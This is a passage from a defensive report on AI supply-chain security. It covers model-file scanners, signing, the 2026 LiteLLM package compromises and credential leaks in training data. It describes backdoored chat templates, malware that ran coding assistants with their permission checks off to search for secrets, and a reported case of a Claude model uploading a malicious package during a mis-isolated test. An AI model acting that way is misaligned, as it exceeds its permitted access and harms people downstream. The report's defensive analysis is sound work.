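PickleScan and ModelScan search for function names on a list of dangerous ones, and the attacks used names that weren't on it. Fickling caught every attack, but it also flagged 94% of the harmless models, so a developer would learn almost nothing from its alarms. ModelTracer, which loads the model and monitors the system operations that follow, did best. It needs more computing and has to run on a machine whose compromise would do the company little harm.

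The researchers designed these attacks to get past scanners, so the table doesn't show how many ordinary malicious files the tools miss. The attacks also need the victim's help. Two work only if the user switches off weights-only mode, which caught all 2,000 models from those two attacks. The third got past that mode in 961 of 1,000 cases, but only after the victim had installed a package that replaced part of Python's standard library. Installing an attacker's package is already a serious security problem, so the result is mainly a warning against installing packages just because a model's instructions list them.

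Scanner alerts can also overstate danger. When Siddiq and colleagues ran the scanner Bandit on the custom code from Hugging Face, it flagged 2,824 repositories, or 7.7% of those with such code. But 78% of its alerts concerned a common Python statement for checking assumptions, which is rarely dangerous, so the 7.7% is not the share of models that are malicious.

### An acceptance procedure

If the company behind the coding assistant builds its next version on an outside model, it should first choose the publisher, preferably the organisation that trained the model, and follow the link from that organisation's own website. This avoids fakes like the Qwen2 copies, but it doesn't help if someone has hijacked the real account or if that organisation unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data.

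Next, the company pins an exact revision, using the long identifier that the hub computes from the repository's contents, and keeps its own copy. Pinning stops later changes, such as Mir2k's new templates, from reaching the company. It also protects against a name takeover, because the new owner's repository won't contain the pinned revision, so the download will fail. However, pinning doesn't remove anything malicious already in the revision. A company that had pinned a Mir2k model in time to avoid the new template would still have had the trojan on its disk.

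The company should then refuse pickle files and remote code, and set its loading software to reject them. This rule would have stopped JFrog's fake Llama model and all three of Pradhan's attacks, without depending on a scanner to recognise them. It does not stop backdoored weights or templates. If the team badly needs a model that exists only as a pickle file, someone can convert it to safetensors on an isolated machine. Remote code can also fetch more files after the company has pinned the model. Siddiq's scan raised 3,803 alerts about code that downloads from the hub without an integrity check.

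Next, the company should run its own scan, whichever hub it uses. For GGUF files, it should also look for data after the last tensor. Hugging Face scans uploads for malware, unsafe pickle files and secrets, but *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found no systematic scanning at TensorFlow Hub or Keras Hub, and no protection at all at PyTorch Hub. A scan can catch known malware and careless attacks, but it can do badly against new ones, as the table above shows.

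Someone also needs to compare the chat template with the original developer's, line by line. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this. An added block that checks the user's message for a particular phrase should stand out. The comparison works less well when companies have customised their templates for good reasons, because it flags those changes too. It also needs a trustworthy original.

The first load should happen on an isolated machine with no credentials and no internet access, while a monitor records what the process does. Any malicious code in the file will then have little to steal and nowhere to send it. But malware can stay inactive when it detects monitoring. The program in the fake OpenAI repository checked for virtual machines and analysis tools. The Mir2k files would also have passed this test, since loading them doesn't start the trojan.

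The company then tests the model's behaviour, including that of the finished version with its real template and quantisation. These tests, like the held-out comparisons used on fine-tuning data, can reveal a general bias but often miss a backdoor.

### What a signature proves

Verifying a signature only requires reading the files as bytes, so the company can do it right after downloading them, before any other program opens them. The publisher computes a hash of the model and signs the hash. The company then recomputes the hash and checks it against the signature. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, an open-source signing framework, bundles the signature with the certificate or public key needed to check it.

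The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) built on this with a format for signing models, in which the signature covers the hashes of all the files in a model's folder. Publishers can sign with their own long-term key or without one, in which case Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate tied to the publisher's login. The second method leaves no long-term key to steal but makes the login more valuable to a thief.

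Adoption of model signing is still patchy. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue with the OpenSSF format, and that Red Hat distributes a tool that checks signatures before a model starts. But users mostly have to set up the checks themselves. Fogel and colleagues found that GGUF files circulate without signatures or records of how they were built. A company that accepted only signed models would probably have to give up most of the models on the hubs.

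*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers often sign only some of a model's files, commonly the weights, so templates and settings can be changed without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would block the attack in that paper. Even then, a publisher can sign a malicious release, just as it can sign a poisoned dataset.

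Quantisation causes a further problem, because the developer signs the original weights but a third party often makes the smaller version that people run. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether an outsider could repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file. Of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 had usable files, and none of those recorded enough about how the publisher had made the file to make this possible. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data were available, and only the record of the software and its settings was missing.

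That record matters because small differences in rounding can change the output. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories using only what the publisher had disclosed, and succeeded with one. After they worked out two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact precision used for each part of the network, they could rebuild seven on a standard PC processor. Most of the files were therefore probably what the publisher claimed, but the published information wasn't enough to confirm it. Checking only that a file is close to the expected one isn't a safe alternative to an exact match, because Liu and Tsai found that a small, targeted edit could go unnoticed among the rounding differences.

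The practical answer for a company is to download the developer's original weights and quantise them itself. The company then doesn't have to trust a third party's quantised file, but some risk remains because someone can design weights that behave well at full precision and badly once quantised. The behavioural tests therefore need to cover the quantised version.

Finally, the company records the model in a bill of materials, a list of everything that went into a product. CycloneDX, a common standard for software, has a version for machine learning. A useful entry includes the publisher, the pinned revision, a hash of every file, the parent model, any adapters, and the tool and settings used for quantisation. The record doesn't detect anything by itself, but it helps when a researcher publishes the hash of a malicious file and the company needs to know within minutes whether any of its machines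 has a copy. KIberblick found the leftover file at Ollama by matching its hash. The record is useful only if the company keeps it up to date, and it won't include a model that an engineer downloaded without telling anyone.

### Outside model, fine-tuning or training from scratch

In their 2024 supply chain paper, Hu and colleagues distinguish three ways of obtaining a model: using a downloaded model as it is, fine-tuning one, and training one from scratch. The first is the cheapest. The company can check the files as described above, but it depends on the supplier's care and honesty for everything in the weights.

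Fine-tuning gives the company some influence over the weights, but the company shouldn't rely on it to clean them. Training on clean data almost removed Sanderson's backdoor but weakened Souly's only slowly. Fine-tuning also adds the risk of poison in the company's own fine-tuning data. Hu and colleagues warn that it can make a model forget some of what it learned earlier, which may include its defences.

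Training from scratch removes the risk of a malicious model file and lets the company record where all its data came from. But the company takes on all the risks of a web crawl and of the training software. If it lacks the staff to manage those risks, it could easily end up with a less trustworthy model than the one it chose not to download.

For most companies, the best compromise is probably to get the original weights in safetensors format from a developer with a reputation to lose, then do the fine-tuning and quantisation in-house. Training from scratch makes more sense for an organisation, such as a defence ministry, that can afford to vet its data and can't take a supplier's word for what is in the weights.

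## Securing the software that builds and runs the model

A company that has checked its model carefully still needs other people's software packages to train and run it. An attacker who gets malicious code into one of those packages doesn't have to break into the company, because the company's own staff or servers will install the code.

### What an installed package can do

When an engineer installs a Python package, the installer also fetches its dependencies. Some packages run code during installation, and most run code when a program first imports them. A package can also add a file that runs every time Python starts. All this code normally has the full permissions of the engineer's account. Python has no built-in way to restrict a package to its stated purpose, so a library for counting tokens could read the engineer's SSH keys, which are used to log in to other machines, or upload files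 to a stranger's server.

An AI gateway is a program that passes requests from a company's applications to several model providers and tracks the cost. It holds especially valuable secrets because it usually stores an API key for each provider. LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway that also works as a Python library. PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) points out that an attacker who takes over one LiteLLM server gets the keys to every model account that server uses.

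An attacker could also take over many poorly protected gateways without using a malicious package. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, reports that 9.6% of about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet accepted a default master key or required no login.

Build and release systems attract attackers for a similar reason. They hold publishing tokens and signing keys, and they run third-party tools such as security scanners. If one of those tools is malicious and can read the publishing token, the tool's author can send malware to all of the company's users. Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026, and its build and release system was central to both attacks.

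### March 2026: a compromised security scanner

LiteLLM's developers used Trivy, a scanner for known security flaws, in their build system. On 19 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP used an automation account belonging to the Trivy project to publish a poisoned version of the scanner. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags on Trivy's add-on for GitHub's build service. Build systems that requested an older version by its tag could therefore receive the attackers' code.

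Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, describe three weaknesses that let the attackers steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials. All the build steps shared one environment, that environment contained long-lived credentials for PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, and the system fetched the Trivy scanner without specifying an exact version. Because the environment was shared, Trivy could read the publishing credentials even though it didn't need them.

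On 24 March, the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI, without changing its source repository. The first, 1.82.7, had malware in the gateway's server code. The second, 1.82.8, also had a startup file that could run the malware even when nobody was using LiteLLM. The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables (settings passed to programs, often including API keys), and sent them to a domain that looked like one of LiteLLM's own.

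The malware also had a bug that kept starting new processes until the machine crashed. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* says people discovered the attack because of these crashes. Without the bug, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with over 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more believable because PyPI runs the registry and can see its logs. The download count also fits the longer period better. LiteLLM normally had about 1,700 installs a minute, and 119,000 downloads would average nearly 3,000 a minute over 40 minutes, but about 780 over 152 minutes. PyPI concludes that between 40% and 50% of installs fetched the newest version.

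The number of victims is harder to estimate, because a build system may download the same package hundreds of times, while one download onto a shared gateway can expose a whole company's keys. The security company SOCRadar estimates the exposure at more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build and release files. These figures measure possible exposure rather than confirmed theft, and they aren't directly comparable with PyPI's download count.

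One victim was Mercor, the training data vendor mentioned earlier, whose clients include AI laboratories. A vendor like this may hold the tasks, example answers and grading instructions that a laboratory has ordered, and a competitor could use them to learn what the laboratory is trying to teach its models. A laboratory could therefore be exposed through Mercor even if it had never installed LiteLLM. An intruder who can also edit a vendor's files could poison the data before delivery.

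SOCRadar traces the March attack to a credential that someone had replaced but not fully revoked. LiteLLM made a similar mistake two months later.

### October 2026: a key that still worked

On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. It contained the master key to an internal copy of the company's agent platform, an experimental tool for running coding agents. Staff soon noticed and overwrote the file's history, but this couldn't remove any copies that other people had already made. Staff also decided that the exposed keys needed revoking, but *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) explains that they never revoked the master key.

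The platform's agents needed a GitHub token to propose code changes. The platform held a token from the account that owned LiteLLM's entire GitHub organisation, although it could have used one limited to that job. On 10 October, more than four months after the leak, an attacker used the master key to enter the platform and take the token, which gave them control of all of LiteLLM's repositories. Two-factor authentication did not help, because GitHub requires the second check before issuing this kind of token and doesn't repeat it before sensitive changes.

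Next, the attacker ran build jobs designed to steal any secrets the build system could read. The jobs collected similar tokens for two engineers and credentials for several internal systems. Zanki (2026) reports in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* that these jobs ran 11 days before the malicious release. An alert for unusual build jobs could have given LiteLLM well over a week to find the intruder.

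The attacker could now use one account to propose a change and another to approve it, which looked like normal teamwork. They tried to make the release system fetch the package from a repository they controlled, but strict approval rules on LiteLLM's release repository blocked the change. They then used the owner's token to turn those rules off.

Normally, one engineer had to start a release, and an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office had to approve it. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule that same week to publish fixes more often. The change let any engineer start a release and any other engineer approve it, and the attacker had tokens for two engineers.

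The malicious version, 1.107.0, appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00 and had it frozen by 13:23. Removing the Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, took until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people who had access. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the package.

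Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* reports that the October malware also ran whenever Python started, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM. The stolen data included cloud credentials, saved browser passwords, tokens for AI development tools and the provider keys in the gateway's database (Cornelißen, 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*). The malware could also load more code from a remote server, so the attacker could do more than the original package allowed.

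Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Wiz thinks this fits a pattern called LLMjacking, in which criminals run models on someone else's account and leave the owner to pay. Martin reported on 26 October that no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach, but this is weak evidence that nobody was harmed, because the attacker was already trying out stolen credentials.

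In both attacks, the attackers used a leaked secret to publish a malicious package, which then collected more secrets. PyPI warns that this can become a cycle, because a developer's machine may hold tokens for publishing other packages. If the company behind the coding assistant had installed either version on its release server, its customers could have been the next victims. Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack.

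### Why the repairs after March did not prevent October

After March, LiteLLM replaced the affected keys and began pinning its build tools to exact versions. It also separated tests, security scans and publishing from one another, and adopted short-lived credentials for PyPI. The company began signing its Docker images. Dholakia and Jaff hoped to let users check that a release came from LiteLLM even if someone had stolen a publishing token.

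These were sensible repairs, but they addressed attacks in which someone steals a publishing token and bypasses the build system. In October, the attacker used accounts with control over the build system, so LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published the malware. As with a signed model file, the valid signature showed where the release came from but not whether it was safe.

PyPI also supports attestations, records showing that a package came through a project's usual release process. A missing attestation could have helped users spot the March versions, which the attackers uploaded directly, but it would not have helped in October.

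Comparing each package with the project's public source code would have been more useful. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* warns about packages that don't match their source, as happened in March. The comparison would probably have worked in October too, because the pipeline took the package from the attacker's repository instead of LiteLLM's. But comparing every release takes work, and compiled code is harder to compare than ordinary Python.

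In its first report on the October attack, LiteLLM said the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls", but the controls weren't really independent because the owner's account could disable several of them. Wang acknowledges that the attacker could have removed the office-device rule with the owner's token, and thinks they used the engineers' tokens to leave less obvious traces. Keeping the stricter rule might have forced the attacker to do something more noticeable, but it probably wouldn't have stopped them.

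The more serious mistake was giving an experimental agent platform a token that could override the release pipeline's protections. Other companies can look for the same weakness by listing every account that can change their release rules, then every machine and tool that holds a token for one of those accounts. The second list should include internal AI agents, even those set up as quick experiments.

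LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key two days after the attack and switched in November to signing without a stored key. Neither change would have prevented the October release, because the attacker used LiteLLM's own pipeline to sign it.

### Attacks that worked differently

In May 2026, between the two LiteLLM attacks, a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages. One of the Python packages was the official one for calling models from Mistral, a French AI company. The attack did not affect LiteLLM, which connects to Mistral's models by sending web requests directly and had never installed the package. Having fewer dependencies gives attackers fewer ways in, but LiteLLM's developers have to write and maintain the Mistral connection themselves.

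In August 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a JavaScript build tool, searched victims' machines for AI coding assistants and prompted them to look for files that might contain secrets. The malware tried to run the assistants with their permission checks turned off, and posted what it found to public repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts. Other programs on a machine should therefore not be able to switch off the limits on what a coding assistant can read.

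In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a cybersecurity test. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the test to the real internet. Any company that tests agents on hacking tasks faces the same risk, so it has to isolate the test from the internet with network controls and check that they work before the test begins.

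### What each control would have stopped

The table compares six common controls against the two LiteLLM attacks. "Users" means the people and companies that installed LiteLLM.

| Control | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning versions and hashes | Would have stopped the theft at LiteLLM and protected users | Would have protected users |
| Waiting three days before installing a release | Would have protected users | Would have protected users |
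| Isolating build steps | Would have kept the publishing token from the scanner | Might have reduced the number of stolen secrets |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Would probably have stopped the direct uploads | Would not have helped |
| Independent release approval | Would have worked only if PyPI uploads required it | Would have worked only if the owner's account couldn't disable it |
| Outbound network limits | Could have blocked the theft of secrets | Could have blocked the theft of users' secrets |

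Pinning means recording the exact version of every dependency, including indirect ones, in a lock file. The lock file should also contain a hash of each package, so the installer rejects any package that has changed. Users whose lock files specified an older version of LiteLLM would not have received the malware in either attack. LiteLLM's official Docker image was not affected in March because it used pinned dependencies.

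Pinning a build tool to a commit hash is safer than pinning it to a version tag, because the hash always identifies the same code and a tag can be moved. Attackers moved nearly all the tags for Trivy's add-on, so pinning it to a tag could have failed. Docker tags have the same weakness. Cornelißen reports that "latest" and several other LiteLLM tags pointed to infected images during the October attack, so a team that used them could have received the malware without deciding to upgrade. A team can avoid this by using the image's hash.

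As with models, pinning doesn't help if the pinned version is malicious, which could happen if a team updated its lock file during an attack. A waiting period reduces this risk by making the installer ignore anything published in the last few days. PyPI uses three days as an example, far longer than either malicious release stayed online. The same waiting period could also have kept the poisoned scanner out of LiteLLM's build system, if someone had removed the scanner within three days of its release.

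Waiting helps only if someone else finds the problem in time. The March malware was discovered because it crashed machines, and an attack without such obvious symptoms could go unnoticed for more than three days. Waiting can also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI recommends combining it with a vulnerability scanner. Two common update tools already skip the delay for security fixes by default.

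Delaying updates can cause problems even when there is no attack. After its experience in March, FutureSearch, a company that uses LiteLLM, began staying a version or two behind. It later deployed a version with a billing problem that LiteLLM's developers had fixed three weeks earlier. A fixed waiting period with exceptions for important fixes is probably better than routinely using old versions.

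Isolating build steps gives each step only the files and credentials it needs. In March, this would have let the scanner inspect the code without access to the publishing token. In October, it might have limited what the attacker's build jobs could steal, particularly if jobs from unreviewed branches had no access to secrets. But isolation alone can't stop someone with an owner's account from changing the settings. It also makes a build system slower to set up and harder to debug.

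If the project had used short-lived publishing credentials, there would have been no long-lived token for the attackers to steal in March. With PyPI's Trusted Publishers, the build service proves its identity and receives a token that soon expires. Malware in the publishing step could still request a token and use it immediately, so this works best when that step is isolated. Trusted Publishers made no difference in October, because the attacker could trigger the real pipeline to publish. But the attacker could have done much less with the agent platform if its GitHub token had been short-lived and limited to proposing changes.

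Independent approval means that a second person checks a release before it is published. An approval rule inside the build system would not have stopped the March attackers, who uploaded their packages from outside it. PyPI lets projects combine Trusted Publishers with a required review on GitHub. That would have helped if no old upload token still worked. In October, the approver would have had to be someone the owner's account couldn't replace or overrule.

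The approver also has to check what is being released. In October, that would have meant noticing that the package came from an unfamiliar repository. Proper review delays urgent fixes, which is why LiteLLM relaxed its rule. A company can prepare for emergencies by giving several people approval devices instead of removing the requirement.

Outbound network limits allow a machine to contact only approved addresses. The malware can still collect secrets, but has trouble sending them out. In both LiteLLM attacks, the malware sent users' secrets to domains resembling LiteLLM's own. A list of approved addresses would have blocked these domains, which someone skimming the network logs might easily have mistaken for genuine ones. In March, a similar limit on LiteLLM's build system could also have stopped the scanner from sending out the publishing token.

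These limits work well for a gateway that needs to reach only a few model providers, but they are harder to maintain for a build machine that downloads from many places. They also have gaps, since most development teams need to allow GitHub, which the Nx malware used to publish what it stole.

If a small company can adopt only two of these controls, lock files and a waiting period are a good choice. They take little work to set up, and either would normally have protected the company from both malicious versions of LiteLLM. A company that publishes software also has to protect its release process, and should start by removing owner-level tokens from tools that don't need them.

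### After installing a bad release

A team that may have installed a bad release should first find out where that release ran. A server's package list won't show a build machine that installed the release, finished its job and was deleted, so the team also needs to check build logs, lock files and Docker images. It should look for packages that brought in LiteLLM as a dependency too. For the October attack, the dangerous period was 11:39 to 13:23 UTC on PyPI and 11:46 to 14:20 for the Docker images.

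The team should disconnect affected machines from the network and save the evidence before cleaning them. PyTorchKR advises deleting the malicious files before installing a safe version. This order is safer because Python's package installer is a Python program, so running it could also run the malicious startup file. The October malware could download more code, so rebuilding an important machine from a clean image is safer than trusting that deleting the known files was enough.

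Next, the team has to rotate every secret the machine could reach, working from a clean machine. For a gateway, this includes every provider key in its database, as well as the cloud and database credentials. The team should start with accounts that can create other credentials or publish software, because an attacker could use those to get back in or reach more victims.

This has to happen quickly. In October, LiteLLM learned of the attack just before 13:00 UTC, and the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials by about 16:10, so a team that heard the news as soon as LiteLLM did would have had roughly three hours. Teams also shouldn't wait for a full explanation. LiteLLM's first account of how the attacker got in was partly wrong, and it published a correction two days later. By then, it was revoking every token for all its internal systems and suppliers, including tokens it had no evidence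 the attacker had taken.

The team then needs to find out whether anyone used the stolen secrets before it revoked them. Signs include unexpected model use or spending, new access tokens, unfamiliar build jobs, and changes to the rules for approving releases. These checks should go back to the time of installation. Rotating a cloud password may not remove an account that an attacker created with it.

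If the team publishes software, it should stop new releases and check recent ones against their source code. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared 20 earlier versions with their source and published the hashes of those it found clean. In October, it removed all but one trusted account from its GitHub organisation while it investigated. This interrupted work, but it stopped the attacker from using any other member's account.

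If an affected machine could write to the training data or model files, the attacker may have changed them as well as stolen secrets. A company that develops models should therefore also compare these files with hashes stored where the machine couldn't edit them. Without such hashes, the company may have to restore the files from a backup made before the bad package arrived and repeat any training done since then.

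## Keeping credentials out of data, code and logs

The malware in the LiteLLM releases searched each machine for secrets, but many secrets leak without malware because someone puts a key where other people or programs can read it. The company behind the coding assistant could expose its own keys this way, and could also collect other people's keys in its training data.

### How secrets get in

Many leaks start when a programmer types a key directly into code, which is called hard-coding. If the code is public, a crawler can collect the key with it. Programmers can also publish a key without knowing it. Websites often combine their scripts into one file, called a bundle, and a badly configured build tool can copy private settings into it. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched about 10 million websites for working keys. JavaScript files accounted for 84% of the exposures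 found, and 62% of those were in bundles. One developer told the researchers that a build tool had published every private setting, including ones the web page never used.

Configuration files and notebooks, which mix code with its output, are also common sources of leaked secrets. AI agents have added a new type of configuration file, used for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. Popular setup guides show users putting a key directly in this file, and some users then publish it with their code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them worked when GitGuardian tested them. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that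 can issue limited, temporary tokens.

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may include support tickets and chat messages, where staff paste passwords while trying to fix something quickly. In 28% of the internal leaks GitGuardian recorded in 2025, the secret appeared only in tools such as Slack and Jira. Another 4% appeared both there and in code, so scanning only the code would have missed most of the secrets leaked in these tools. Secrets also leak in public bug trackers. *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs* (2024) examined about 54,000 suspicious strings from issue reports and judged 5,881 to be real secrets, based on context and without testing whether they worked.

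Users also put secrets into prompts, for example by pasting an error message that contains a database password. An agent can do this without the user noticing, because many agent frameworks copy tool output into the model's prompt. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 17,022 skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and scripts for agents, and found credential leaks in 520, including 83 malicious skills. Ordinary debugging messages caused 73.5% of the vulnerabilities. When an agent runs the code, a line meant to show a key on the programmer's screen sends it to the model. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that repository scanners can miss these leaks, because the output may never be saved to a file.

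### A logging fault at LiteLLM

On 18 March 2026, six days before the first malicious LiteLLM release, the company reported a leak that involved no attacker. Each request to a LiteLLM gateway has headers, short fields sent with the main text, and one of them usually contains the caller's API key. The gateway needs the headers to handle the request but isn't supposed to log them.

Customers can add their own guardrails, which are checks that the gateway runs on each request. Some guardrails returned the entire request when a pass or fail would have been enough. LiteLLM logged the result without removing the headers, so readable keys went into its spending logs and into traces, the step-by-step records that engineers use for debugging. According to LiteLLM's incident report, administrators could see the keys in the spending logs, and anyone with access to the tracing system could see them in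 the traces. The company listed the duration of the exposure as unknown.

The fault affected only customers whose guardrails returned the whole request. It exposed keys to people who were allowed to read the logs but not to use the keys, though it didn't let outsiders into the gateway. LiteLLM told affected customers to upgrade, check which logs they had kept, limit access to those logs and rotate any credentials that might be in them. If a customer later used the logs as fine-tuning data, the keys would have gone into the training set.

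Developers can prevent this by logging only fields they know to be safe. Braintrust's *LiteLLM instrumentation may record provider credentials* describes a similar fault in the company's own tracing software, fixed with a list of approved fields. Logging everything and hiding only the fields known to contain secrets fails when a customer gives a credential an unexpected name.

Code that masks credentials can also fail or cause new problems. Intruder, a security company, lists an older LiteLLM flaw in which the software masked only the first five characters of each key. In September 2026, LiteLLM reported that a change meant to mask credentials in its retry records had made those records roughly double in size with every retry. When one customer's model provider and Redis database failed at the same time, a process grew to 61 GB of memory and the customer's service crashed. Code that removes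 secrets from logs therefore needs testing under failure conditions, when programs log the most.

### What the counts measure

The best-known counts of leaked secrets come from companies that sell tools for finding them. A large number is good for their business, so it matters how each company decided what to count.

*Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes how Truffle Security ran TruffleHog, its open-source secret scanner, on Common Crawl's December 2024 archive of 2.67 billion web pages. The scan counted only secrets that TruffleHog could use to log in to the relevant service. It found 11,908 working secrets on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in 970. One key appeared 57,029 times.

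The login test makes the scan good evidence that public crawls contain working keys. The title goes further than the evidence, because Leon scanned the public archive and had no access to DeepSeek's training data, which may have been filtered. Demir and colleagues also object that the scan didn't separate sensitive keys from keys that are safe to publish.

GitGuardian's newest annual count is much larger, at 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, up 34% on 2024. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, up 81%. The count can include keys that don't work, because GitGuardian counted keys with a distinctive format without a further check. It counted matches from some less reliable detectors only if the secret was valid when it first appeared, and used a trained filter to remove likely false alarms.

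*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes the previous year's figure as a vendor measurement, not a census, and GitGuardian's revision of its 2024 count supports that. GitGuardian originally reported 23.8 million secrets for 2024, but after improving its filter and recounting, it now reports about 21 million.

The same report found that 3.2% of commits listing Claude Code as a co-author in 2025 contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. This is the source of the widely repeated claim that AI-assisted code leaks twice as many secrets. However, the Claude Code commits were also about twice as long for much of the year, so the rate per line may have been similar, and GitGuardian didn't compare the same developers with and without the tool. The 3.2% figure is also weak evidence about current coding assistants, because the gap had closed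 by December 2025, when Claude Code commits contained 13 secrets per 1,000, down from 31 in August.

Wiz's *Exposure Report*, a 2025 survey of the Forbes AI 50 companies with a presence on GitHub, found leaked secrets at 65% of them. Wiz calls these secrets "verified" but doesn't explain how it checked them. It also searched more thoroughly than most scanners do, going through old versions of files, deleted copies of repositories and employees' personal accounts. At one company, a leaked Hugging Face token gave access to about 1,000 private models, and employees' keys for an experiment-tracking service exposed training data. A thief with those keys could have learned a lot about the company's models without breaking into its network.

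Academic counts are smaller, mainly because researchers searched fewer places and tested only keys they could check safely. Demir and colleagues confirmed 1,748 working credentials for 14 services by asking each provider whether it accepted them. El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich (*The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed*, 2025) found 215 in cloud storage left open to the public. Both teams regard their figures as lower bounds. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) reports 3,418 different tokens detected in 4,846 AI applications hosted on model hubs. Many were in source code on Hugging Face, even though it uses TruffleHog to look for secrets.

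These numbers can't be added or directly compared. For someone preparing a web corpus, Leon's count is the most relevant, since it comes from the kind of archive developers train on. A crawl that saves only a page's original text would probably miss most of Demir's keys, because only 5% of the cases were in the page as the server first sent it.

### How detectors work

Scanners usually begin with known patterns. Many providers start their keys with a fixed prefix or use a fixed length, so a scanner can search for strings of that form. For secrets without a standard format, it can measure how random a string looks, using Shannon entropy:

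H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is each distinct character's share of the string. If one character repeats throughout, H is 0. A hexadecimal string (digits 0–9 and letters a–f) scores 4 if all 16 characters appear equally often. The word "password" scores 2.75, and eight different characters score only 3, so the measure can't reliably tell a short random password from an ordinary word.

The third method is live verification, in which the scanner tries the suspected key with the service it seems to belong to. Demir's team used harmless requests, such as asking Amazon which account a key belonged to, and didn't store the replies.

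Secret scanners often mistake file hashes for credentials. For example, a web page may refer to an image by a hash of 40 hexadecimal characters. TruffleHog's pattern for GitHub tokens also accepts 40 hexadecimal characters, and the hash looks random enough to pass an entropy test, so the scanner can rule it out only by testing whether GitHub accepts it. Demir and colleagues collected 1.9 million possible GitHub tokens, and only 119 worked, about one in 16,000. For Stripe, a payment service whose keys have a distinctive prefix, 42% of the possible keys worked, and most of the others were real keys that were no longer valid.

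A scanner can miss a key that a script stores in two halves and joins in the visitor's browser. Neither half is long enough to match the scanner's pattern, so the scanner never tests the key. Anyone watching the page's network traffic can still read the key once the script sends it. Demir's team heard from one developer who admitted scrambling keys specifically to stop scanners from flagging them.

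Live verification also misses secrets it can't test, such as the password to a database on a private network. GitGuardian estimates that 46% of critical secrets have no automatic test, so a team that fixes only verified leaks would leave some of its most dangerous leaks unfixed. Machine-learned detectors can judge these secrets from the surrounding code, but *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) argues that researchers need to re-evaluate these detectors because some of the examples used to test them also appear in their training data.

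### Deleting a secret doesn't disable it

If a company finds a stranger's GitHub token in its crawl, it can delete the token from the corpus so that its next model won't learn it from there. But the token may still be on the original page, in a public web archive, in other developers' copies of that archive and in models that have already trained on it. Anyone who gets it from one of those places can log in with it until the owner revokes it, after which GitHub rejects every copy.

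The company can't revoke a stranger's token, but it can report the token to the provider. Truffle Security decided that contacting about 12,000 website owners was impractical, so it worked with the most affected providers, which revoked or replaced several thousand keys.

Owners often delete an exposed key without revoking it. Demir and colleagues notified the owners of the websites where they had found keys, then checked the keys daily for two weeks. In that time, the number of exposed keys fell by 50%, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%. After nearly six months, 44% of the keys that had worked at the start no longer did. By then, the number exposed had risen again from 706 to 1,019, probably because some sites accidentally republished them. El Yadmani and colleagues found owners who closed their public storage without revoking the secrets in it. In Chen's study, secrets that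 developers had removed from 107 repositories remained in more than 50 independent copies.

Leaked secrets can stay valid for years. GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022, and 64% still worked in January 2026, compared with 77% of those it found in 2025. The difference is small even though owners of the 2022 secrets had three more years to act, which suggests that an owner who doesn't revoke a key fairly soon may never do so. These percentages leave out keys that owners revoked before GitGuardian first tested them, so they overstate how long a typical leaked key lasts.

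Demir and colleagues found that working keys had been visible on websites for an average of 12 months. A key that a crawler collects today could easily still work when a model trained on that crawl is released publicly.

### What to do about a leak

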